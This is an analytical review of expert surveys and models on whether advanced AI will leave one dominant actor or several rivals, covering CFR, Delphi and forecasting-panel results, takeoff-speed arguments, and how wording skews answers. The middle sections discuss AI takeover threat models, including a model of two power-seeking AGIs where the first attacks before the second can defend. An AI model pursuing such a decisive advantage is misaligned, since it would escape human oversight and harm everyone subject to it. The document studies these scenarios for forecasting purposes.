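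Participants were asked whether companies would release AI systems that can do AI research, since withholding them could help a leader stay ahead. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such systems to themselves, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. In 12 interviews, participants mentioned the desire to keep an advantage over competitors as a reason to withhold the systems. In ten, they mentioned the need for revenue as a reason to release them. In three, they doubted that companies could keep their advances secret for long, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries.

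A company gains time by keeping its best system secret, but that may not be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one. They add that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power, but they don't estimate how likely either outcome is.

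## Surveys on power concentrating in a few companies or states

Some surveys have asked experts how concentrated power over AI will be, but haven't mentioned singletons or decisive advantages. Many respondents expected a few companies or states to become very powerful, or worried that they would. But a few powerful actors can still be rivals, so these answers are weak evidence about whether one of them will dominate the rest.

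### Two or three developers, or dozens

From April 30 to June 16, 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed experts about AI and the balance of power in 2035. It emailed its individual and corporate members and the members of the Council of Councils, its international network of foreign policy institutes. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, though only 237 people addressed every section.

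Respondents used a slider to show how many actors would be able to develop frontier AI. The slider ran from 0, "two to three actors capable of building frontier AI systems", to 100, "dozens of actors with independent frontier AI development capacity". Frontier AI meant the most advanced systems at the time being forecast, so someone could expect dozens of companies to match today's best models by 2035 and still choose 0.

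In CFR's survey, 46% of respondents predicted that capabilities would concentrate and 54% predicted that they would spread. Answers clustered toward the two ends of the scale, and only 10% fell between 40 and 60. The respondents were clearly split, and they also expressed a lot of uncertainty about their predictions. By contrast, when the median singleton forecast on Metaculus was 50%, the forecasters could have been either split or unsure.

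In a shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the two camps have incompatible views of the technology. If AI keeps improving mainly through larger models, more data and more computing power, frontier development will stay too expensive for all but a few developers. If breakthroughs make good models smaller and cheaper, many more can compete. This is their interpretation, and they also suggest that people may have understood "diffusion" differently.

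The slider allowed that because CFR described only its two ends. Suppose someone expects ten developers and takes the ends to mean 2.5 and 36. Their forecast could count as concentration or as diffusion, depending on whether they think in absolute numbers or ratios. In absolute numbers, ten is much closer to the concentrated end, at about 22 on the slider. In ratios, it would be at about 52, because ten is four times 2.5 and 36 is 3.6 times ten.

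Age made a large difference:

| Age | Respondents | Expect concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 35–49 | 65 | 61% |
| 50–64 | 64 | 53% |
| 65 and over | 95 | 32% |

Excluding the oldest group, about 57% of these respondents predicted concentration, so the overall majority for diffusion depends on who belongs to CFR and its partner institutes. The sample was 84% North American. Only 17% of those who gave their field worked mainly in AI or computer science research, and 39% rated their familiarity with technical developments in AI at 4 or 5 out of 5.

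CFR also asked which events would change these estimates. More than 60% of respondents thought a serious accident or the nationalization of a leading AI lab would concentrate capabilities, and 53% thought a conflict between the United States and China would. More than 65% thought a major open-source release, or a coalition of Global South countries formed to obtain computing power, would spread capabilities. Most expected large protests over AI to have minimal effect.

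The answer about nationalization is a little odd, since there would still be three developers if a government took over one of three labs. Respondents may have expected the government to shut out the other labs, or may have been thinking about power instead of the number of developers.

### Why a few rivals count as both concentrated and multipolar

An oligopoly is a market with a few powerful sellers, and the term can also describe a world with a few powerful states. On CFR's slider, an oligopoly of two or three developers is the most concentrated outcome possible, but in the literature on singletons, the same world is multipolar as long as none of the developers can dictate to the others.

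The slider had no separate position for a single developer. A respondent who expected one company to build all frontier AI would have had to choose 0, as would one who expected three evenly matched companies. The 46% may therefore include people who expect a unipolar outcome, but nobody can tell how many.

Economists also use the word "dominant" when there are several actors. The Kent Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, asked whether the need for competition and innovation justified US antitrust investigations of "the dominant firms in artificial intelligence". Of the 39 economists who answered, 30 agreed or strongly agreed, eight were uncertain and one disagreed. Charles Wyplosz agreed but wondered whether these markets were already "strongly contested". Jan Pieter Krahnen, who was uncertain, saw a natural monopoly problem, meaning that one company might be able to serve the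 market more cheaply than several. Even a monopolist might not be able to overpower a government, and the economists were judging a policy rather than forecasting how many companies would survive.

Clara, an imaginary respondent, expects two or three companies to lead AI development in 2035. She thinks they will probably limit one another's power.

| Developers of frontier AI in 2035 | Clara's probability | Chance that one actor then comes to dominate the world |
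|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 60% |
| Two or three | 85% | 5% |
| Dozens | 10% | 2% |

Clara gives a 90% chance to three developers or fewer. Her probability for a unipolar outcome is

$$0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.85 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.02 \approx 7\%$$

Clara can put the slider close to the concentrated end and call a singleton very unlikely without contradicting herself. Someone who expects dozens of developers under a world authority that can shut down any of them should do the opposite, putting the slider near 100 and predicting a singleton.

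CFR's other slider comes closer to that second case. Respondents used it to rate how coherent AI governance would be, from each major country running its own competing framework to all major countries following common rules with enforcement mechanisms. More than 80% of respondents put coherence below 50 out of 100, and the median was 29. Common rules on AI would be much less than a world government, so people who doubt that countries will agree even on those presumably see little chance of a treaty creating a singleton by 2035, though they might still expect one to be created by force.

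CFR plots the two sliders against each other to get four possible worlds. If 46% of respondents expected concentrated development and at least 80% expected fragmented governance, at least 26% must have expected both (46 + 80 − 100). Most of that group probably pictured a few rivals with no common authority above them.

More than 70% of respondents thought a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, and 43% thought it would concentrate capabilities. Brandt and Segal found the second result surprising, and suggest that respondents were thinking of Cold War arms control, which tried to limit how many actors had nuclear weapons. A treaty that restricted frontier AI to a few licensed developers and could be enforced everywhere would be a step toward forming Bostrom's singleton by agreement, even if the developers stayed separate companies.

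### Companies that gain power over governments

In CFR's survey, 75% of respondents thought nonstate actors would gain leverage over the state, and almost 70% thought frontier AI labs would gain the most political leverage of any nonstate actor. Only 5% believed domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI.

Regulatory capture was among respondents' top concerns, along with job losses and democratic backsliding. Brandt and Segal describe regulatory capture as AI labs gaining power over the governments that are supposed to oversee them. Brandt and Segal don't give the percentage of respondents who chose it.

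Capture can change the number of powerful actors in either direction. If one company came to control the government of the strongest state, two actors that had checked each other would become one, which might be strong enough to dominate everyone else. If five companies each gained influence over a different regulator, governments would be weaker but no actor would be dominant. CFR's results don't distinguish between these cases, since "frontier labs" is plural and leverage over a state can mean anything from effective lobbying to complete control.

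According to the takeaways article, 68% of respondents expected AI's productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or a small number of private actors. This answer is also broad, because the advanced economies include many countries and hundreds of millions of people, a much wider distribution than control by three companies. In the full results, slightly more than half expected the gains to end up with a few in the most developed economies.

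### Concentrated power as a risk

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a larger study, a three-round Delphi in which 272 experts judged how harmful various AI risks would be (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). One of the 24 risks was "power centralization", which the researchers defined as AI-driven "concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups", leading to unfairly distributed benefits and more inequality.

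Experts rated the severity of the risks they knew about from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and gave probabilities for each level of harm by 2030. They did this once for a world that takes no additional measures against AI risks and once for a world that takes practical, cost-effective ones. These were the five risks with the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | With practical measures |
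|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The 18% is the chance of a catastrophe, not the chance that power will become concentrated. An expert certain that three companies would control AI by 2030 could still give a catastrophe a 2% chance if she expected them to behave well. A catastrophe also doesn't require one dominant actor. The threshold was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society, and a few companies that overcharged the whole world might cause losses that large. The scale's closest example to a singleton was "authoritarian lock-in", listed under catastrophic harm to society, but experts gave one combined probability for all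 the ways to reach the threshold.

The definition also combines power with inequality, so an expert who expected AI to make shareholders rich without giving them control over governments could still rate power centralization as severe.

"Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing to deploy AI and releasing unsafe systems as a result. Experts gave almost the same severity to too much rivalry and too much concentration. Both problems can occur in an oligopoly, where a few companies race one another and together hold great power over everyone else. The groups of experts who rated the two risks only partly overlapped, so the averages don't show how many people held both views.

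Experts expected practical measures to reduce the chance of catastrophe from power centralization by 7 percentage points, less than the reduction of about 10 points they expected for competitive dynamics. One participant explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their power hard to reverse by technical means alone. But the gap of about 3 points is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for the 18% estimate runs from 12.1% to 24.8%.

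All the experts, whatever their specialty, also named the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If the experts had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each one.

### Forecasts that come close to market or computing share

Forecasts of the largest AI company's future share of the market or of the world's computing power would be more informative than ratings of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, would be a natural source because it regularly surveys a panel of experts. The panel had 339 members when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first three rounds. The headline results of those rounds, and of the fourth and ninth, include no forecasts of market share, computing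 share or the number of leading developers.

The fourth round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, came closest to covering concentration of power. The median expert expected the world's very large data centers to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The forecast indicates how much computing power there might be but not how many companies would own it.

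Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's share of the total and adding up the squares. One divided by the result is the effective number of companies:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

If ten companies owned 9.2 gigawatts each, the effective number would be 10. If one owned 82 gigawatts and ten others owned 1 each, it would be about 1.3. A forecast of 92 gigawatts in total would be correct in both cases, but a forecast of the effective number would distinguish them.

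The panel's median expert also expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, compared with $14.2 million in late 2025. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that, by the end of 2032, at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion or more. That would give very few people control of a lot of wealth, but it could also mean more competitors, since a company would no longer need thousands of employees to challenge a large rival.

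The ninth round included a question about power within states. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, two of the world's ten largest economies are currently authoritarian. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest would be authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Each of those governments would hold concentrated power at home but could still have rivals abroad, including each other.

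The institute's scenario of rapid progress describes AI's capabilities but not who controls it, and a comment on *Introducing LEAP* disputes the wording of the panel's scenario question. The same scenario appears in a separate survey of economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes. Economists gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance. If it happened, the median respondent expected the richest 10% of Americans to own 75% of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050. But a tenth of the population is more than 30 million people, too many to count as one actor. The richest 10% last held 80% of the wealth in 1939, when the United States was one of several great powers.

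## How answers about dominance relate to views on takeoff speed

Survey answers about takeoff speed can indicate views about dominance only if speed affects how many actors hold power, or at least if respondents think it does. The theoretical case for a link is reasonable, though much depends on what happens to the leader's rivals. The survey evidence for a link is very limited.

### How a lead in months becomes a lead in capability

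The case begins with exponential growth. If AI systems double in capability every $d$ months, and the leading project is $L$ months ahead, its systems are ahead by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}$$

If AI capability doubles every 12 months, a six-month lead makes the leader's systems about 1.4 times as capable as the runner-up's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable, which might leave a rival helpless even if it could have held out against the smaller gap.

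Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from Bostrom's 2014 book in which progress speeds up. An AI takes nine months to get from human level to crossover, the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. If the leading project starts six months before the next one, it reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reaches crossover. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage.

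If both phases take ten times as long but the lead is still six months, the leader finishes in month 120. By then the rival is two years past crossover and only six months from finishing, so the leader has much less chance to become dominant.

*Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) explains why people concerned with AI safety care how quickly an AI could gain a decisive advantage. If it could do so in a very short time, it would be much more important to get its values right on the first try.

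### Whether rivals speed up too

A slow takeoff might also produce a dominant actor. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a forecast he had heard from Paul Christiano. He argued that even then there is at least a 30% chance that one AI project or one AI will be able to take over the world.

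Kokotajlo's argument rests on military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guesses that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world. If a 30-year lead was enough to conquer the world in the industrial era, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster. Technology companies sometimes have leads of that size today.

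Kokotajlo also thought a project could keep its lead. He argued that leaks and spying wouldn't become 10 to 100 times faster, because the project would still consist of people working in ordinary institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors were already funding AI companies that had gone years without a profit.

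In his main scenario, the leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months partway through the takeoff. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but a speedup of 10 to 100 times makes them equal to only 5 to 50 years. The lower half of that range falls short of the 30 years his argument needs.

Kokotajlo himself later found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a leader has 30 secret ideas. A rival that discovers ten ideas a year is three years behind, but if its pace rises to 100 a year, it is less than four months behind, although the leader still has the same 30 secrets. A 30-year lead at the old pace would have meant 300 secret ideas, so the leader is as far from that kind of advantage as it was before everyone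 sped up.

In the formula above, $L$ and $d$ have both fallen to a tenth of their earlier values, so their ratio hasn't changed. Whether a faster takeoff favors the leader depends on whether $L$ stays fixed while $d$ falls.

Kokotajlo compares AI projects to cars accelerating onto a highway. If two identical cars enter the ramp three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. The same happens with projects if they all keep all their ideas secret. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, and the lead grows slightly in distance but becomes much shorter in time.

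He concluded that there is a strong automatic force against a decisive advantage when many projects contribute to the takeoff, but he still considered one possible. He thought a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead. The company also wouldn't need to fight the American government if it could take control of that government through lobbying and activism backed by advanced technology. Christiano, whose forecast he had started from, agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

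One reader of the review suggested that AI research might speed up much more than leaking and spying do, in which case secrets would last longer relative to the pace of discovery. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would be enough. I think people who expect the same takeoff speed can reach opposite conclusions about dominance because they disagree about how fast ideas will spread.

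Rivals could also join forces. In his original essay, Kokotajlo replied that AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, so pooling it is harder than pooling trade. He added that a successful coalition would count as a project with a decisive advantage, but admitted that this description fits badly when the coalition includes almost everyone.

Even a very large lead in AI might not let one actor dominate a state with nuclear weapons. In a summary of a podcast interview about AI and nuclear deterrence, Rodriguez reports the guests' view that an attacker could almost never be confident of success, because nobody can rehearse a first strike on the actual target. A strike that destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 300 warheads would leave 15. If 15 warheads are enough to deter an attack, a faster takeoff could give the leader far better AI without letting it dictate to its nuclear-armed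 rivals.

### When takeoff speed drops out

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of the "polarity problem" makes the assumptions easier to see. It concerns two power-seeking AGIs, the first of which attacks as soon as it can while the second prepares a defense. The model has four parameters:

- Takeoff time ($TT$): how long each AGI needs, after it comes into existence, to start acting autonomously and become able to attack or defend.
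- Lag time ($LT$): how long after the first AGI's takeoff begins the second one's begins.
- Attack time ($AT$): how long the first AGI needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defense time ($DT$): how long the second needs to plan and carry out a defense.

An attack succeeds, and the outcome is unipolar, if it comes before the defense is ready:

$$TT + AT < LT + TT + DT$$

Takeoff time appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, which leaves $AT < LT + DT$. So a ten-day takeoff and a ten-year takeoff lead to the same outcome if the other three numbers are the same.

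Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defense takes three, and the second AGI is 15 days behind the first. The defense is ready 18 days after the first AGI finishes its takeoff. That is 12 days before the attack, so the outcome is multipolar. If the lag were 60 days and the attack took six, the first AGI would win easily.

But speed can return through the other parameters. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that attack and defense times will both be shorter if the AGIs are very advanced by the end of takeoff. Suppose they are advanced enough to do both $k$ times as fast, while the lag stays the same. The condition for a unipolar outcome becomes

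$$\frac{AT}{k} < LT + \frac{DT}{k}, \quad \text{or} \quad AT - DT < k \times LT$$

In the example with the 15-day lag, $AT - DT$ is 27 days, so the outcome becomes unipolar once $k$ is above 1.8. If the lag also becomes $k$ times shorter, $k$ cancels out and speed again makes no difference. The effect of speed therefore depends on whether the gap between the projects shrinks as fast as everything else, which is the same condition Kokotajlo encountered.

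Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that abrupt progress could lengthen the lag between the leading project and its rivals, because after one project makes an unpredictable jump, it might be a long time before another does. Having more competing projects should shorten the lag and also means more opponents to defeat. An AGI that isn't sure it is in the lead has more reason to defend itself than to attack. These effects could produce a multipolar outcome even in a fast takeoff.

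The cancellation depends on two assumptions that may well be false. One is that both AGIs have the same takeoff time. If safety precautions stretched the leader's takeoff to 100 days, a less careful rival that started 15 days later and needed 60 days would finish first. The other is that timing alone decides who wins, so that a completed defense stops any attack, however capable the attacker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the course of the takeoff can matter if the odds instead depend on the two sides' relative capability, and in that case Bostrom's argument still has force.

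### The link in Emerj's interviews

In the interviews discussed so far, only Emerj asked the same people both how AI would surpass humans and whether it would unite or fragment. *How Will We Reach the Singularity* sorts the answers to the first question into several scenarios. Eight people described "intelligence creep", a gradual process of automation and small improvements. Five expected humans to merge with machines, three expected AI modeled on the brain, two expected an intelligence explosion, and one, Robin Hanson, expected emulations of human brains.

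Emerj reports that none of the people who expected intelligence creep predicted a united AI. Most predicted fragmentation, and a substantial number chose "neither or both". The firm thinks this makes sense because slow growth gives competitors time to keep up and institutions time to adapt.

The pattern fits the theory, but it could easily be a coincidence. Only about five of 24 answers predicted a united AI in the first place. If all eight gradualists were among the 24, and the five united answers had fallen on people at random, the chance that none of the eight would have got one is

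$$\frac{\binom{19}{8}}{\binom{24}{8}} \approx 10\%$$

It would be higher if some of the eight hadn't answered.

The interviewees' reasons suggest another explanation, which is that the same belief can give someone reason to expect both slow progress and many specialized systems, without thinking that one causes the other. Emerj quotes Andras Kornai, Miguel Martinez and Alex Lu as gradualists who also expected fragmentation. Kornai and Martinez thought general intelligence was a very hard problem, and Lu thought no single system could answer every question.

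The explosion group has only two members, though it should be the best test of the opposite case. One of them, Michael Bukatin, expected artificial programmers to build better artificial programmers but said he didn't know whether AI would unite or fragment. The groups for brain-like AI and for merging with machines are also too small to show a pattern. Emerj's three quoted predictions of a united AI came from Roman Yampolskiy, Igor Baikalov and Eyal Amir, and none of them gave a fast takeoff as the reason.

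Emerj also found that people who predicted a united AI tended to expect the singularity sooner. But this doesn't show how fast they expected takeoff to be. Someone can expect human-level AI in 2030 and then a thirty-year takeoff, or human-level AI only in 2150 and then a takeoff that lasts a week.

The finding about dates partly overlaps with the finding about gradualists, because most of the people who gave late dates were gradualists. According to Emerj's *When Will We Reach the Singularity*, 34% of respondents gave a date after 2060, which would be ten people if 29 answered. Seven of the eight gradualists were among them. The other three were Hanson, who expected fragmentation, and two people from the group that expected a merger with machines. Neither Hanson nor any of the gradualists predicted a united AI, so at most two of the roughly five people who did could have given a date after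 2060.

The people who predicted that AIs would unite through cooperation gave earlier dates for the singularity than those who predicted a winner-takes-all contest. This goes against the speed argument. If an early singularity meant that one leader would pull away, the order should have been reversed. But only about five people gave these answers, so this evidence is no stronger than the rest.

### What Kilian's clusters contain

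In their survey, Kilian and colleagues found two groups of related conditions, one containing fast takeoff and centralized AI and the other containing multipolar and decentralized AI. These groups seem to show the link more clearly, but the way the researchers formed them doesn't support the conclusion that participants associated speed with concentration.

The researchers first calculated correlations between whole dimensions, such as takeoff and diffusion. A correlation runs from −1, when one score always falls as the other rises, to 1, when they rise together perfectly. They scored each dimension by averaging the ratings of its conditions, which hides which conditions a participant rated highly. A participant who rates centralized AI at 90, multipolar at 10 and decentralized at 50 gets the same diffusion score, 50, as one who rates them at 10, 90 and 50. The correlation of 0.97 between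 diffusion and race dynamics therefore doesn't show which kind of diffusion went with which kind of race.

The researchers then calculated correlations between individual conditions and drew a network linking those that were strongly correlated. They divided the network into groups using greedy modularity maximization. This algorithm starts with each condition in its own group, repeatedly merges the two groups that most increase modularity, and stops when no merger would increase it. Modularity measures how many links fall inside groups compared with what chance would produce.

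The network used impact scores as well as likelihood scores, and the impact scores seem to explain the result. Here are the average ratings of the conditions in each group, leaving out three superintelligence scenarios for which the paper reports no ratings:

| | Group with fast takeoff and centralized AI | Group with multipolar and decentralized AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean impact | 73 | 32 |
| Range of impact | 53–88 | 12–56 |
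| Mean likelihood | 49 | 55 |
| Range of likelihood | 27–70 | 37–78 |

In this survey, high impact meant a bad effect. The two groups hardly overlap on impact but overlap across most of the range for likelihood. One group contains an arms race, weak international governance and power-seeking AI, and the other contains international cooperation, strong governance and ideal safety standards. The algorithm seems to have separated frightening conditions from reassuring ones. Fast takeoff and centralized AI belong together in that sense, whether or not respondents thought one would lead to the other.

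Some conditions in the same group can't occur together. The group with fast takeoff includes both an institution and a lone individual as the developer of the first advanced AI, and multipolar and decentralized AI are also alternatives to each other. Slow takeoff isn't in either group, and the moderate, uncontrolled takeoff is in the same group as the fast one. So even if the groups did reflect which conditions participants expected to occur together, they wouldn't show that participants associated slow takeoff with many actors.

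### Why the paired scores aren't joint probabilities

Kilian and colleagues also gave a score to each pair of conditions, which looks like an estimate of how likely the two are to occur together. They calculated it by averaging the two separate ratings. For human-level AI (0.51) and a competitive takeoff (0.55), the score is

$$\frac{0.51 + 0.55}{2} = 0.53$$

This can't be the probability that both conditions hold. Even if the ratings were probabilities, the joint probability couldn't exceed the lower one, 0.51, and could be as low as 0.06. If the conditions were independent, it would be about 0.28 (0.51 × 0.55).

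Averaging also makes it impossible for the scores to reveal a link between speed and polarity. These are the paired likelihood scores for two takeoff speeds and two kinds of diffusion, calculated from the published averages and shown on a scale of 0 to 100:

| | Centralized | Multipolar | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 41.5 | 55.5 | 14 |
| Slow takeoff | 35.5 | 49.5 | 14 |

The difference is half the gap between the ratings for multipolar and centralized AI, and it would be 14 points for any takeoff speed. The same four average ratings would produce the same table whether all participants believed that a fast takeoff guarantees centralized AI or that speed makes no difference.

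The researchers sorted the pairs into four clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups items with similar scores into a number of clusters the user chooses. One of the scenarios, "Emergence", combines a fast takeoff, centralized AI and an arms race. These conditions all had high impact ratings, and the researchers describe the scenario as less likely but more consequential than the others. The scenario is coherent enough for planners to use, but it does not include any participant's estimate of how likely centralized AI would be if takeoff were fast.

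### From views on speed to a forecast of dominance

To turn a view on speed into a forecast of dominance, one needs two conditional probabilities as well as the probability of a fast takeoff. If "slow" covers every takeoff that isn't fast, then

$$P(\text{unipolar}) = P(\text{fast})\,P(\text{unipolar} \mid \text{fast}) + P(\text{slow})\,P(\text{unipolar} \mid \text{slow})$$

Three imaginary people, Dora, Emil and Farah, all think a fast takeoff has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, an 80% chance of leaving one dominant actor. They disagree only about what would happen after a slow takeoff.

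| | P(unipolar \| slow) | From fast takeoffs | From slow takeoffs | P(unipolar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 5% | 8% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| Emil | 20% | 8% | 18% | 26% |
| Farah | 50% | 8% | 45% | 53% |

All three think a fast takeoff makes dominance more likely, and all put 90% on a slow one, so they would give the same answers to a survey about speed. Yet Farah expects a unipolar outcome and Dora considers one improbable. With 90% on a slow takeoff, a ten-point change in $P(\text{unipolar} \mid \text{slow})$ moves the final forecast by nine points, while the same change in $P(\text{unipolar} \mid \text{fast})$ moves it by one. Even if Emil became certain that a fast takeoff leads to dominance, his forecast would rise only from 26% to 28%.

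This makes the debate between Kokotajlo and his critics matter more to the forecast than the claim that a fast takeoff favors the leader. For someone who doubts that takeoff will be fast, most of the uncertainty about dominance concerns slow takeoffs. Even in Emil's case, slow takeoffs account for about 70% of the chance of a unipolar outcome (18 out of 26).

The 10% in the example matches the median probability that researchers gave, in several surveys, for machines far surpassing humans within two years of human-level AI. The 80% is invented. Replacing it with a median from another survey and multiplying the two would be a mistake, because the respondents would be different people and might have a different kind of takeoff in mind. For instance, a two-year takeoff is only moderate on Bostrom's scale.

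Multiplying medians can go wrong even when the same people answer both questions:

| | P(fast) | P(unipolar \| fast) | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Person 2 | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Person 3 | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Median | 10% | 80% | 2% |

The median answers to the two questions multiply to 8%, but the median respondent sees only a 2% chance of a fast takeoff that ends with one dominant actor. These figures can differ because the respondent with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. To avoid this mismatch, a surveyor has to multiply each respondent's own answers before taking the median.

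No survey seems to have asked people how likely one dominant actor is after a fast takeoff and how likely after a slow one, though an obscure one may have. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked for the probability of each scenario given that an AI catastrophe had occurred. Its scenario of a single hostile AI includes a quick rise to power by definition, so the answers estimate the share of catastrophes that would involve both speed and a single AI. Working out how often a fast takeoff that ends in catastrophe would involve a single AI also requires the share of catastrophes that respondents expected to follow a fast takeoff of any kind, which the scenario questions didn't cover.

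## How wording, answer scales and samples move the numbers

Nobody seems to have used two different wordings to ask comparable groups whether advanced AI will leave one dominant actor or many, so the effect of wording on those answers is unknown. The best evidence comes from surveys on other AI topics, especially those by AI Impacts, which gives different versions of a question to random subsets of researchers. Because the subsets are random, a large gap between their answers has to come from the questions.

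### Three questions about extinction and two about dates

In 2023, AI Impacts asked how likely future advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. A second version asked about the same outcomes, but with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. A third was the same as the first but added "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives all three wordings, and Grace and colleagues report the answers:

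| Version | Answers | Gave at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

The second version describes one way the first could come true, so it can't be more probable. Yet its median was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. The doubling overstates the difference, because with round-number answers the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of respondents say 10% or more. The share who did so was only four percentage points higher for the second version than for the first, with a margin of error of about five points. The ten-point difference between the second and third versions is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

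A polarity survey could have the same problem. Respondents might give "one AI will dominate" a lower probability than "one AI will improve itself beyond the reach of its rivals and dominate", even though the second is a special case of the first, because the longer version is easier to imagine as a story.

The way AI Impacts asked for dates had a much larger effect. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. Their date of 2047 therefore combines forecasts of roughly 2040 and 2057. Asking how likely a dominant actor is by 2050 would probably produce a different forecast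 from asking when the chance will reach 50%.

The largest gap was between two questions that sound almost the same. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have made full automation seem harder. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Since two such similar questions produced forecasts 69 years apart, surveys about a "singleton" and a "dominant actor" could also get very different answers for reasons unrelated to what people expect.

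### When a share of votes looks like a probability

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to its expert panel. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance, by 2030, of the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, raised two objections.

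First, panelists had to choose which of the three scenarios would best match reality. They had no "none of these" option, so a world with far less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. The chance that a scenario is the best match can be much higher than the chance that it comes true.

The second objection was that the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. Someone who thinks 30% of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure. The commenter compared this to an election forecast, where an expected 55% of the vote doesn't mean a 55% chance of winning.

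Two panelists can expect the same average vote share for an answer but give it very different chances of winning. Suppose one panelist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". She answers 23% but thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning the vote. A second panelist sees a 60% chance that "rapid" will narrowly win with 38% of the vote and a 40% chance that nobody will choose it. He also expects an average share of about 23% (0.6 × 38%).

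The institute accepted the first point and agreed to add the "best matching" qualification. One co-author of the report defended the question, explaining that a later vote by the panel makes it possible to reward good forecasts on a subject with no objective measure. After further criticism, including from a forum user called titotal, the institute also reworded the result in its announcement, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

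Whether one actor dominates is just as hard to measure objectively, so a survey could use the same method and ask what share of experts will say in 2050 that one does. The answers would be forecasts of expert opinion, and they could be high either because respondents expect one actor to dominate or because they expect experts to disagree about whether one does.

### How the answer scale affects the answer

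The institute had found an even larger effect in a 2023 study, which AI Impacts discusses. College graduates who estimated the risk of human extinction as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

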